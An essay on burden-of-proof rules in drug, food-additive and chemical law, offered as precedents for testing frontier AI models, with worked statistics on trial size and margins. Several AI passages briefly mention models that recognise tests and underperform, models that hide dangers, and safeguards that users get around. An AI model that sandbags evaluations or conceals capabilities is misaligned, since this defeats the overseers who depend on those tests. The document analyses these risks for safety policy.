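# Who must prove safety: burden-of-proof rules for drugs, chemicals and the environment as precedents for AI

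## Who has to prove what

Every safety law needs a rule for products whose dangers nobody has measured. Governments have set different rules for drugs, food ingredients, industrial chemicals and pesticides. Lawyers usually describe the differences in terms of the burden of proof. Under some laws a company must show that its product is safe before selling it, and under others it may sell the product until a government agency shows that it is dangerous. Governments now face the same choice over frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which might help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. The older laws have been in force for decades, so there is a record of each approach's effects.

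The phrase "burden of proof" covers at least four separate questions, so two laws that both "put the burden on the company" can have opposite effects.

### Four questions in one phrase

Well into the twentieth century, American courts used "burden of proof" to mean two different things, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). One was the *burden of production*, the duty to supply evidence, and the other was the *burden of persuasion*, the risk of losing if the evidence does not settle the question. The case concerned the Labor Department's "true doubt" rule, under which an injured worker won a claim when the evidence on each side was equally good. Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner for 31 years, won benefits for black lung disease under that rule. The Court held the rule unlawful because federal law on agency procedure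 puts the burden of persuasion on whoever asks for an order, in this case the worker.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) shows how much can hang on this. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a Maryland boy with learning disabilities, wanted the school district to pay for his private schooling. An administrative judge found the evidence close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district. The same judge looked again, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. (The Supreme Court finally put the burden back on the parents, as the side asking for something.)

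The Court added that very few cases end in a tie. That may be true of hearings where both sides bring experts, but it is much less true when nobody has tested the chemical in question. The philosopher Carl Cranor's *Information Generation and Use Under Proposition 65* (2008) cites a 1984 National Research Council survey of 12,860 substances that industry produced in volumes above a million pounds a year, 78% of which had no toxicity information. With gaps that large, whoever bears the burden of persuasion loses most of the time.

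The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be for the party with the burden to succeed. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. A company might meet the civil standard with a few good studies but never meet the criminal one.

The last element is the *default outcome*, what the law allows when the regulator says nothing or no data exist. Courts seldom have to consider this because a judge must eventually rule, but an agency can stay silent for years.

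California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, answers each question separately. As Cranor describes it, the state lists chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm, largely on evidence that other scientific bodies have already produced. Once a chemical is listed, any business that knowingly exposes people to it must, by default, warn them. To skip the warning for a carcinogen, a business must produce the exposure data itself and persuade a court, on the more-likely-than-not standard, that the lifetime cancer risk is no greater than 1 in 100,000.

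### What the default does on its own

Suppose a company wants to sell a spray sealant for bathroom tiles. The law requires it to file a study of rats that breathed the spray and to persuade an agency that the sealant is more likely safe than not. The agency has 90 days to review the file. The study shows lung scarring at doses close to what a user would inhale, so a reviewer who read it would reject the sealant. But the agency has enough staff to read only 40 of the 100 files it received that quarter, and no one reads this one.

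The sealant goes on sale on day 91 if silence counts as permission, but not if it counts as refusal. The study, the company's duties and the standard are the same in both cases.

If the reviewers approve 30 of the 40 files they read and refuse 10, then 90 products reach the market where silence means permission, and 30 where it means refusal. If the 60 unread files resemble the ones they read, the first rule lets through about 15 products that the agency would have refused, and the second keeps out about 45 that it would have approved.

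The default also changes how companies behave. A company that profits as long as the agency hasn't acted has little reason to help speed up the review, or to run a study that might bring bad news. *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004) argues that US environmental law made this worse, because it didn't require companies to assess the harm they might do and penalised those that made such assessments with extra regulation. *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen, 2006) discusses a remedy called the "penalty default", an idea borrowed from contract law. The legislature deliberately picks a default that companies will dislike, and lets a company escape it by providing information or a better plan. Proposition 65 is one of the paper's examples.

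Cranor sorts health laws by roughly these features. Some require testing and approval before sale, as US drug law has done for safety since 1938. Some require only that the company notify the agency and hand over any data it has, as the US chemicals law of 1976 did. Others leave the agency to build a case after the product is on sale. Cranor blames this last kind for the missing toxicity data, but the 1984 survey supports that only in part. A duty to produce evidence helps, but the survey also found no toxicity data for 25% of drugs and 36% of pesticides, which needed approval before sale.

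People who want to "shift the burden of proof" usually want to move both the burden of persuasion and the default. The law professor Noah Sachs defends doing both in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011). He argues that when a product poses a serious threat, regulation should apply by default even if the science is uncertain, and the product's proponent should have to overcome that default. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had called this principle "literally paralyzing" because regulating also carries risks, which the principle would seem to forbid too. Sachs answers that US drug review already works this way without paralysis, and that a law can let a company meet its burden by showing that benefits outweigh costs. That seems right, since a statute can specify which risks count and how much proof is enough, which a bare principle cannot. But the 45 good products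 would still be stuck in the pile, and someone has to decide whether that loss is acceptable.

### Hazard, risk and two kinds of mistake

A *hazard* is the capacity of a substance or system to cause harm, whatever the exposure or use. *Hazard vs. Risk*, from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), gives the example of a shark in the sea. Linseed and bitter apricot kernels can release the poison hydrogen cyanide when chewed, which is a hazard at any serving size.

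*Risk* is the likelihood and severity of harm under actual conditions of exposure or use. Swimming with the shark is a risk. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) expects no harm from the cyanide in those foods if people follow the consumption instructions, so in that case the hazard poses little risk.

A test for danger can report a danger that is not there. This error, a *false positive*, may keep a useful product off the market. The test can also miss a real danger, which is called a *false negative* and may allow a harmful product onto the market.

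### Why "no effect seen" is not "no effect"

Small studies can easily produce false negatives by accident. The *statistical power* of a study is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 100. A trial with 30 patients has a $1-0.99^{30}$ chance of seeing at least one case, or about 26%, so roughly three in four such trials would find no liver failure. With 300 patients, the chance of seeing at least one case rises to 95%.

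The same arithmetic, run backwards, gives a limit on what a clean result can establish. Suppose each patient independently has probability $p$ of suffering the harm. The probability that all $n$ patients escape it is $(1-p)^n$. How large could $p$ be before a clean result became surprising, in the sense of having less than a 5% chance of happening? The limit is where

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking natural logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so $np \approx 3$ and

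$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the *rule of three*, if there are no events in $n$ independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is about $3/n$. Zero cases in 30 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10% (9.5% without the approximation). Zero cases in 300 lowers the limit to 1%. Lowering it to one in a million takes three million patients with no cases.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) published the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* as a reminder to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or even no complications from the newly popular endoscopic operations. A run of 40 operations without complications is still compatible with a complication rate of about 7%.

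A law that requires a company to show no harmful effect demands very little unless it also sets a minimum study size, because a weaker study is more likely to find no harm.

### Ruling in and ruling out

For AI, the evidence comes mostly from *capability assessment*, which means testing and judging whether a model can do a specified dangerous thing. *Declare and Justify* (2024), by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the usual procedure. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful act, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer delays release or further training until it has dealt with the risk.

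Testers use proxies because nobody can run the real experiment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that testers cannot watch an amateur build a biological weapon with a model's help, but they can check whether the model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. Testers also run "uplift" trials, which measure how well people carry out a difficult task with the model's help.

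A model's test results depend heavily on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to bring out the most the model can do. They may reword prompts, give the model software tools, or train it further on the task. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an example from the same year. On a benchmark of software security flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. After another team built better tools around the same model, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. The first result had greatly understated what the model could do.

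*Safeguards* are filters, monitoring and access limits that reduce harm without removing a capability. In the older vocabulary, a dangerous capability is a hazard, and safeguards reduce the risk. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, developers are distributing models with expert-level biological and chemical abilities behind safeguards that people can consistently get around.

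A developer or regulator can allow a model's release unless tests *rule in* a dangerous capability, meaning they show that the model has it. Alternatively, they can hold the model back until tests *rule out* the capability, meaning they show that the model lacks it. The two policies lead to different decisions only when the test results are unclear, in which case the model is released under the first policy but not the second.

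Showing that a model has a capability is easier than showing that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a test network once, it can break into that network. Showing that it can't requires a claim about every method anyone might try, including methods nobody has invented yet. Barnett and Thiergart argue that current testing cannot support such a claim because it establishes only a lower bound on a model's abilities. The rule of three is not much help here, because it assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the conditions that matter, and attackers are not a random sample of users. Three hundred failed attempts with a poor method are little evidence that the first attempt with a good one will fail. Some models can also tell when they are being tested and may underperform, and the Singapore Consensus lists tests that remain reliable in such cases among its research priorities.

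*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while a model which passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering biology questions is much easier than helping a novice make a weapon. This is compatible with Barnett and Thiergart's position, though it looks like the reverse. Righetti is discussing tests that are easier than the real task, and a model that cannot do the easy task is unlikely to manage the hard one. That inference still depends on testers drawing out what the model can do, and it is most convincing for weak models, which fail by a wide margin. *Safety Cases* (2024) asks developers who argue from inability to show such a margin, because later improvements in the tools around a model may add to what it can do. As models get stronger, the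 margin shrinks and the argument weakens.

When a developer cannot rule out a hazard, the result can be more testing rather than a ban. Under one developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company will test in more depth, with more elicitation, if preliminary tests cannot rule out a hazardous capability. The paper gives the policy half marks on elicitation because it lists sensible techniques but does not show that the company would try as hard as a real attacker.

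### The 2023 argument for making companies prove safety

*Shifting the burden of proof*, a 2023 essay posted to an online forum on AI safety, objected that some people who test models had come to presume a model safe if they found no danger. It called this a dangerous precedent and argued that developers should have to supply evidence of safety, which a government or government-approved body would then review.

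Its main reason was that the worst case is the permanent loss of humanity's future, whereas caution would delay safe AI by some years. Its second was that tests would probably never catch all the dangers, especially in models with an incentive to hide them. Its third was that developers would probably have more money, expertise and access than any outside auditor, much as drug companies do, which is why the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes those companies do the research. The parents in Schaffer's case made a similar argument, saying that the school district held the facts. The Supreme Court accepted that schools have a natural advantage in information, but found that Congress had already dealt with it by giving parents the school's records and a right to an independent evaluation. Outside testers of AI models would need comparable rights for the same reasoning to apply to them.

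Several readers objected in the comments. One agreed that the burden belonged on companies but thought the FDA a poor model, because it has often kept out medicines that were effective and fairly safe. That reader preferred aviation, whose regulators have a better reputation. Another replied that aviation regulators have an easier job, because too much caution there mostly costs money, whereas a drug regulator can cause deaths by acting too slowly or too hastily. The reader's example of slowness was Covid vaccines, which the FDA approved later than Britain did. On this view, AI regulators will also be blamed for both kinds of mistake, so the FDA's troubles make it the more instructive comparison. This is a good reason to study the problems the FDA faces, but it doesn't show that the FDA has solved them.

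A blunter objection was that nobody knows what proof of a model's safety would look like, so a duty to prove it "beyond a reasonable doubt" would in practice ban AI development. The essay's defenders replied that a burden of proof is different from a ban. How different depends on the standard of proof and on what happens by default when a company doesn't meet it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that, according to Britain's AI Security Institute, tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. If regulators required proof beyond a reasonable doubt and refused approval by default, the objector would be right, at least until the science improves. One commenter suggested a "burden of evidence" instead, which would oblige companies to test rigorously and report what they found. This is a burden of production, and it doesn't settle what happens to a model when the report is inconclusive.

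## Drugs proved safe before sale, from 1938

Congress put the burden of proof for new drugs on their makers in two steps, in 1938 and 1962. Before 1938 a company could sell a drug without telling the government anything about it, and officials who wanted it off the market had to prove a case in court.

### Policing drugs already on sale

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and misbranded drugs. The government could remove a drug for its labelling only if it showed that the label was false and misleading, as Meadows recounts in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (2006). In 1910 officials seized a worthless product called Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer. The government lost the case because the Supreme Court held that the law did not cover false claims about what a drug could cure. Congress banned such claims in 1912, but prosecutors had to prove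 that the seller intended to defraud. Lee Barlett, a former shirt salesman, sold an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes. Prosecutors produced the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury still found for Barlett.

*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes the disaster that followed. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported demand for a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, and the company sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". More than 100 people died, many of them children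 with sore throats.

Selling an untested poison was legal, so the FDA could seize the elixir only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal grounds to seize it. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles, and they recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons.

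A few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, and medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys. So a law that only required companies to run such tests, without government review of the results, might well have prevented these deaths, but Congress went further.

### Sixty days to object

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a company to apply to the FDA with evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The agency could refuse if the evidence did not show that the drug was safe, so the company bore both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion. But the default favoured the company, because an application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the FDA postponed that date, to the 180th day at most.

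*Durovic v. Richardson*, a 1973 decision by the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, shows how the agency dealt with that time limit. The promoters of Krebiozen, a supposed cancer drug, applied in 1954 and again in 1961. Each time the FDA refused to file the application, saying it was incomplete. The promoters argued that the 1954 application had taken effect anyway once the time ran out. The court disagreed, because the period began only when the FDA accepted a complete application. Being able to refuse incomplete applications was useful to the FDA only if its staff reviewed them in time. In 1961 it sent its eight-page list of deficiencies 57 days after the date on which it considered the application received.

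Between 1938 and 1962 the FDA let 9,457 drug applications take effect. The law generally required makers to prove only safety, so some of these drugs reached patients even though the agency doubted that they worked. The maker of Lutrexin, a drug for premature labour and threatened miscarriage, submitted studies that the FDA thought were too poorly controlled to support the company's claims. The FDA told the company so but let the application take effect.

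### Silence becomes refusal

The German firm Chemie Grünenthal sold thalidomide as a sleeping pill, and thousands of babies in Western Europe were born with malformations linked to it. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had kept it off the American market. This was a success for the 1938 law, as Ballentine points out, but the news aroused public interest in drug regulation. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug prices and the poor evidence that drugs worked, and he already had a reform bill pending. Congress passed it in October 1962.

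The U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* bar companies from selling a new drug without approval. The FDA has 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, but if it misses the deadline, the drug stays off the market. The FDA must refuse approval if the tests "do not show that such drug is safe", or if it has too little information to decide. It must also withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the original case for safety, even if nobody has proved the drug harmful.

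The other large change required companies to supply "substantial evidence" that a drug works. The law defines this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. Congress chose "substantial evidence" over "preponderance", the usual more-likely-than-not standard. It may be a lower standard on paper, since it depends on what experts could conclude rather than on which side has the better case, but it was demanding in practice because it restricted what counted as evidence. FDA rules excluded isolated case reports and did not allow uncontrolled studies to be the sole basis for approval.

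### Re-examining 4,000 drugs

Some 4,000 of the drugs that had come through the old system were still on sale in 1962. Their makers had two years to find substantial evidence of effectiveness, and the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences and its National Research Council to set up expert panels to judge the results. According to the Supreme Court in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), the panels found that 70% of about 16,500 claims lacked substantial evidence. They found only 434 drugs, roughly one in nine, effective for everything their makers claimed.

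Some of these drugs may have worked despite the lack of good evidence, but their makers had sold them for years without finding out, and the law had given them little reason to check.

Hynson, the maker of Lutrexin, offered the panel a list of published articles, one unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. The FDA asked for more, found it inadequate and withdrew approval without a hearing. The Court agreed that the agency could skip the hearing when a company had no study that met the basic standards, because the agency could never finish the job if it had to hold a hearing for every doubtful drug. But a majority thought that Hynson had offered enough to earn one. Under this burden of production, a company had to produce some evidence of the right kind before the FDA had to argue about how persuasive it was. The Court was still settling the procedure 11 years after Congress changed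 the law.

### Permission to test, and three phases

Well-controlled investigations need human subjects, so the 1962 law also covered the trials. It let the FDA require reports of earlier tests, including animal tests, that were good enough to justify giving the drug to people. Investigators generally had to obtain their subjects' consent. Today a company files an investigational new drug application, and both the FDA and an ethics board review the trial plan. The default at this stage still favours the company, which may start the trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency orders a hold.

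Trials then usually go through three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to see how the body handles it and what doses people tolerate. In phase 2, they give it to up to a few hundred patients with the disease to look for signs of benefit and common side effects. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The results of one phase help to justify exposing more people in the next.

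Approval rests mainly on the *pivotal* trials, which are usually in phase 3. For decades the FDA normally wanted two. By convention, a trial counts as a success if a drug with no effect would have done so well by luck no more than 2.5% of the time, or 1 time in 40. (Statisticians call this a one-sided 2.5% error rate.) If the trials are independent, the chance that a useless drug succeeds in both is

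$$\frac{1}{40}\times\frac{1}{40}=\frac{1}{1600}.$$

That figure assumes the company runs exactly two trials. If it runs four and needs only two of them to succeed, the chance rises to about 1 in 276, so a regulator has to know about the failed trials too.

### From two trials to one

In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, and Vinay Prasad, then a senior official there, announced that one pivotal trial would be the new default for approving a drug. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, accept that a second trial cuts the chance of approving an inert substance from 250 in 10,000 to about 6. But they argue that companies seldom test inert substances any more, because they now understand how most drugs act on the body before starting a large trial. A single trial can cost $30 million to $150 million and take years. The company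 must still supply other confirming evidence, such as results from related drugs, and the FDA may ask for a second trial if the first has flaws or the drug's mechanism is unclear.

Prasad and Makary's argument depends on how many candidate drugs work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works. If approval requires one successful trial, 90 effective drugs and about 22 useless ones pass, so a fifth of the drugs that pass are useless. If it requires two, 81 effective drugs pass and probably at most one useless one. But if 500 of the 1,000 work, a single trial passes 450 effective drugs and about 12 useless ones, so under 3% of those that pass are useless. They in effect claim that drug development has become more like the case where 500 work, though their article doesn't estimate the proportion.

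The change is smaller than it sounds. Congress has allowed approval on one trial plus confirming evidence since 1997, and single trials already supported most approvals in some fields, such as cancer. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 the most common number of studies supporting a new drug was one. Under the new default, a reviewer must explain why one trial is not enough, whereas previously the company had to justify relying on one. Prasad and Makary expect this to matter because people and institutions tend to stick with defaults. They also expect a "surge in drug development", but the consumer group Public Citizen notes that they cited no evidence for this prediction.

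The FDA's formal document, revised draft guidance published in June 2026, is more cautious, and the statute has not changed. Under the draft, companies may rely on one rigorous trial "in some cases", according to the law firm McGuireWoods. *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that how much confirming evidence they need may depend on how strong that trial is.

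### Ruling out heart attacks

Most of this concerns proof that a drug works. It is harder to prove that a drug does not have a particular effect, and the clearest example comes from drugs for type 2 diabetes. Companies had won approval for these drugs by showing that they lowered blood sugar. Then a published analysis suggested that rosiglitazone, which was widely prescribed, increased the risk of heart attacks. Krentz and Hompesch, in *Cardiovascular Safety of New Drugs for Diabetes*, identify this as the main reason for what the FDA did next.

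In *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a guidance document, the FDA asked companies to show that a new diabetes drug did not raise cardiovascular risk by an unacceptable amount, and it set numerical limits. The measure was the *risk ratio*, the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths among patients on the drug divided by the rate in the comparison group. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.8 means a rate 80% higher. Because chance affects any trial's results, the FDA looked at the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data. That bound had to be below 1.8 before approval. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company would generally have to run a further trial after approval to show that the bound was below 1.3.

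How large a trial does this take? Suppose that the two groups are the same size, the drug has no effect on risk, and the trial records $D$ events in total, about half in each group. The standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio, which measures how far luck typically moves it, is then about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{D/2}+\frac{1}{D/2}}=\frac{2}{\sqrt{D}}.$$

The upper bound lies $z_a = 1.96$ standard errors above the estimate. The estimate itself may come out too high by luck, but 90% of the time it will be no more than $z_b = 1.282$ standard errors above the truth. For a harmless drug to have a 90% chance of passing, both allowances must fit between $\ln 1 = 0$ and the logarithm of the margin:

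$$(z_a+z_b)\,\frac{2}{\sqrt{D}}=\ln(\text{margin}),\qquad\text{so}\qquad D=\frac{4(z_a+z_b)^2}{(\ln \text{margin})^2}.$$

A margin of 1.8 needs about 122 events, and a margin of 1.3 needs about 611. If 2% of patients have an event each year, the first requires about 6,100 patient-years of follow-up and the second about 30,500. The FDA wanted companies to enrol older and sicker patients, partly because they have more events and partly because they would be taking the drug once it was on sale.

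Passing the first test was weak evidence that a drug was safe. With 122 events, a drug that truly raised the risk by 30% would still pass about 44% of the time, which is why the FDA wanted the second test. A drug could also pass in a very large trial that showed harm. With about 460 events, an estimate of 1.5 would have an upper bound of 1.8 but a lower bound of 1.25, which is good evidence that the drug is dangerous. The FDA warned in its guidance that an estimate of 1.5 "would not be reassuring" even if the upper bound was acceptable.

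Companies completed many of these trials over the next decade. None found an increased risk of heart attacks or other events caused by blocked blood flow, the FDA reported in *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), the draft that replaced the 2008 guidance. Some found a reduced risk, and the FDA approved Jardiance and Victoza to prevent cardiovascular deaths in people with diabetes, according to the professional society RAPS.

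The FDA's advisers met in 2018 and wanted further trials to depend on warning signs in a drug's earlier results rather than on a single rule for every drug. The 2020 draft instead sets minimum amounts of testing. Companies should have at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure in phase 3, with 1,500 patients taking the drug for at least a year and 500 for at least two, and include set numbers of patients who are over 65 or have heart or kidney disease. These minimums are much easier to meet than 611 events, but they rule out less. By the rule of three, finding no cases of a new harm in 1,500 patients is still compatible with a rate of up to 1 in 500.

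It would be easy to conclude that the 2008 rule was a waste because it caught nothing. The record does not support that conclusion.

Without the rule, companies might never have run the trials that showed that some of these drugs prevented deaths. The rule may also have led companies to drop risky drugs early, and those drugs would not appear in the completed trials. But every company had to pay for a large trial, even if its drug had given no cause for concern.

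### What strict proof costs

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the 1962 amendments. The number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half, and he blamed the law for most of the drop. He calculated that patients lost far more from the missing drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones. His argument rested partly on sales of new drugs before 1962, which had held up well after launch. This suggested that doctors had not wasted much money on drugs that didn't work.

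One reply is that other things changed at the same time. Thalidomide would have made companies and doctors more cautious under any law. Another is that sales reflect what doctors believed, and doctors can be wrong for a long time. The expert panels found no substantial evidence for most of the claims they examined, including claims for drugs that had sold for years. That weakens Peltzman's estimate of the benefits, but it doesn't show that the costs were small, and patients who die waiting for an effective drug are much harder to identify than those killed by a harmful one.

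Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat looked for the error rate that would do the least total harm, given how bad each kind of mistake is for a particular disease. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, they favoured a false-positive rate of about 25%, ten times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, they favoured a rate below 2.5%.

In the earlier example of 1,000 drugs, if 100 of them work, requiring a second trial keeps out about 22 more useless drugs but loses 9 more good ones. The second trial is worth requiring unless losing a good drug is more than about 2.4 times as bad as approving a useless one. For a fatal disease with no treatment, losing a good drug could easily be worse than that, so the answer varies. But someone has to choose the weights, and a looser rule may change which drugs companies bring forward. If requiring only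 one trial attracted another 1,000 useless candidates, about 25 of them would pass.

The FDA has moved some way towards this approach. In January 2026 it issued draft guidance on Bayesian statistics, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. Companies usually have to tune these methods to keep the false-positive rate low, and critics say this makes them reject too many good drugs, according to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026). In some cases, the draft lets a company and the FDA agree on a design without that constraint.

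Some of the delay came from the FDA's slowness in reading applications, not from the standard of proof. In 1992 Congress made drug companies pay fees towards the cost of review, which let the agency expand its reviewing staff by 60%. By 2002 its goal was to review every application for a new drug within 10 months, though companies still had to prove just as much. Also in 1992, the FDA formalised "accelerated approval", which lets a drug for a serious disease go on sale based on an early sign such as tumour shrinkage, provided the company later confirms the benefit.

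### A margin for AI uplift

The diabetes method would suit uplift trials of AI models. A regulator would set the largest acceptable increase in advance, and the developer would have to show that the upper bound of the estimated increase falls below it.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this kind. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers off. The participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions on laboratory tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. The main measure was how many completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).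 The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The difference is not significant by the usual test, but the result fails the FDA's 2008 test because 2.62 is well above 1.8. The models may have made no difference or even reduced the success rate, but the result is also compatible with their having more than doubled it.

The trial was unlikely to pass such a test because the researchers designed it to detect a large benefit. They expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. With only nine successes, even identical results in the two groups would have given an upper bound of about 3.7 by the approximation above. Getting 122 successes at the same rate would take about 2,100 participants, and getting 611 would take more than 10,000. A cheaper option is to follow the FDA's use of sicker patients by recruiting people with more laboratory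 training, who would succeed more often. They may also be more like the people a regulator worries about, but testing them would reveal less about how much AI helps complete beginners.

A regulator would also have to decide whether a ratio is the right measure. If 1 in 10,000 people could succeed without AI, a ratio of 1.8 adds fewer than one success per 10,000 attempts. If 6.6% could, the same ratio adds about five per hundred. For a weapon that could kill thousands, the number of extra successes matters more than the ratio, and that number depends on how many people try.

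Whatever the measure, the margin has to be set before the result is known. Otherwise, a developer that had seen an upper bound of 2.62 could argue that 3 was a reasonable limit. The FDA's two-stage version, with a loose margin before sale and a tight one afterwards, would let a developer release a model while a larger trial continued. That works only if the regulator can reverse the decision when the larger trial goes badly. A company can shut down a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded, so a downloadable model would have to meet the tighter margin before release.

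## Food ingredients companies declare safe themselves, from 1958

The Food Additives Amendment of 1958 extended the requirement for approval before sale to food additives, and its text was stricter than the drug law of its time. A new drug could go on sale if the FDA did nothing for 60 days, but a new food additive stays off the market until the agency issues a regulation allowing it. The company must show a "reasonable certainty" that the intended use will do no harm, and another clause bars additives that cause cancer. But Congress exempted substances that experts already recognised as safe, and the FDA has long let companies decide for themselves which substances qualify.

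### Additives that are not additives

The law defines a food additive as any substance whose intended use can reasonably be expected to make it part of a food or affect the food's characteristics, but excludes substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe for their intended use. These substances are called GRAS, short for "generally recognized as safe". Because they are not legally additives, the approval requirement does not apply to them. According to *Whose Burden Is It Anyway?*, legislators had salt, pepper, sugar and vinegar in mind.

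A substance used in food before 1958 may qualify on experience from common use alone. Anything newer needs "scientific procedures". In *Center for Food Safety et al v. Price et al* (2021), the federal judge Vernon Broderick explains that this means evidence of the same quantity and quality as the FDA would require to approve an additive. That evidence is normally published, since experts cannot generally recognise a substance as safe from data that only the company has.

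Common use is good evidence against quick and obvious harm, but much weaker evidence against a slow increase in a common disease. People had eaten partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fats, for decades before the FDA ruled in 2015 that they were not GRAS.

### From petitions to notices

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *FDA Should Strengthen Its Oversight of Food Ingredients* (2010) says the FDA published a list of substances "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) in 1959 but conceded that it could never list them all. In the late 1960s, research linked cyclamate, a sweetener on the list, to cancer in rodents. The FDA banned it, and President Nixon ordered a review of the rest of the list.

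From 1972 a company could also petition the FDA to affirm that its own ingredient was GRAS. The agency published the petition, invited comments, reviewed the safety evidence and published a detailed explanation of its decision. The process was voluntary, and it was thorough but slow. The FDA received fewer than 100 petitions between 1987 and 1996.

In 1997 the FDA proposed replacing petitions with voluntary notices. A company sends the agency its reasoning and evidence, and the agency aims to reply within 180 days. It may reply that it has no questions, that the notice does not give a sufficient basis for calling the substance GRAS, or that it has stopped its review at the company's request. A "no questions" letter is not an approval. According to *Secret Ingredients*, the FDA expressly states in these letters that it has not made its own determination.

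The FDA ran this notice system for 19 years before making the rule final in 2016. Companies sent about 34 notices a year, roughly four times the rate of petitions. The agency therefore learned more about what was in food, but it could not tell what share of GRAS decisions companies were reporting.

### How to sell a new ingredient and tell nobody

Suppose a company wants to thicken frozen meals with a protein from a bean that few Americans have eaten. It first defines the use, including which foods will contain the protein and how much, because GRAS status applies to a particular use rather than to the substance itself. The FDA accepts caffeine in cola, for instance, but not in alcoholic drinks.

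The company then estimates how much of the protein people will eat and compares that with the doses in published safety studies. It also needs a basis for saying that experts generally agree it is safe. It can cite review articles or reports from scientific bodies, or convene a panel, whose members may be its own staff or people a consultant picks and pays.

If the panel is satisfied, the company concludes that the use is GRAS. The protein is therefore not a food additive and needs no approval, so the company can start selling it that day. The company must have evidence of safety, but it doesn't have to notify the FDA or show the evidence to anyone.

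The FDA can disagree later, and if it is right, the company has been selling an unapproved additive. But the agency first has to find out that the company is using the ingredient. One international food company told GAO that it made about five GRAS decisions a year without notifying the FDA. If an unknown ingredient makes people ill, investigators may struggle to identify it among the dozens of others in a meal.

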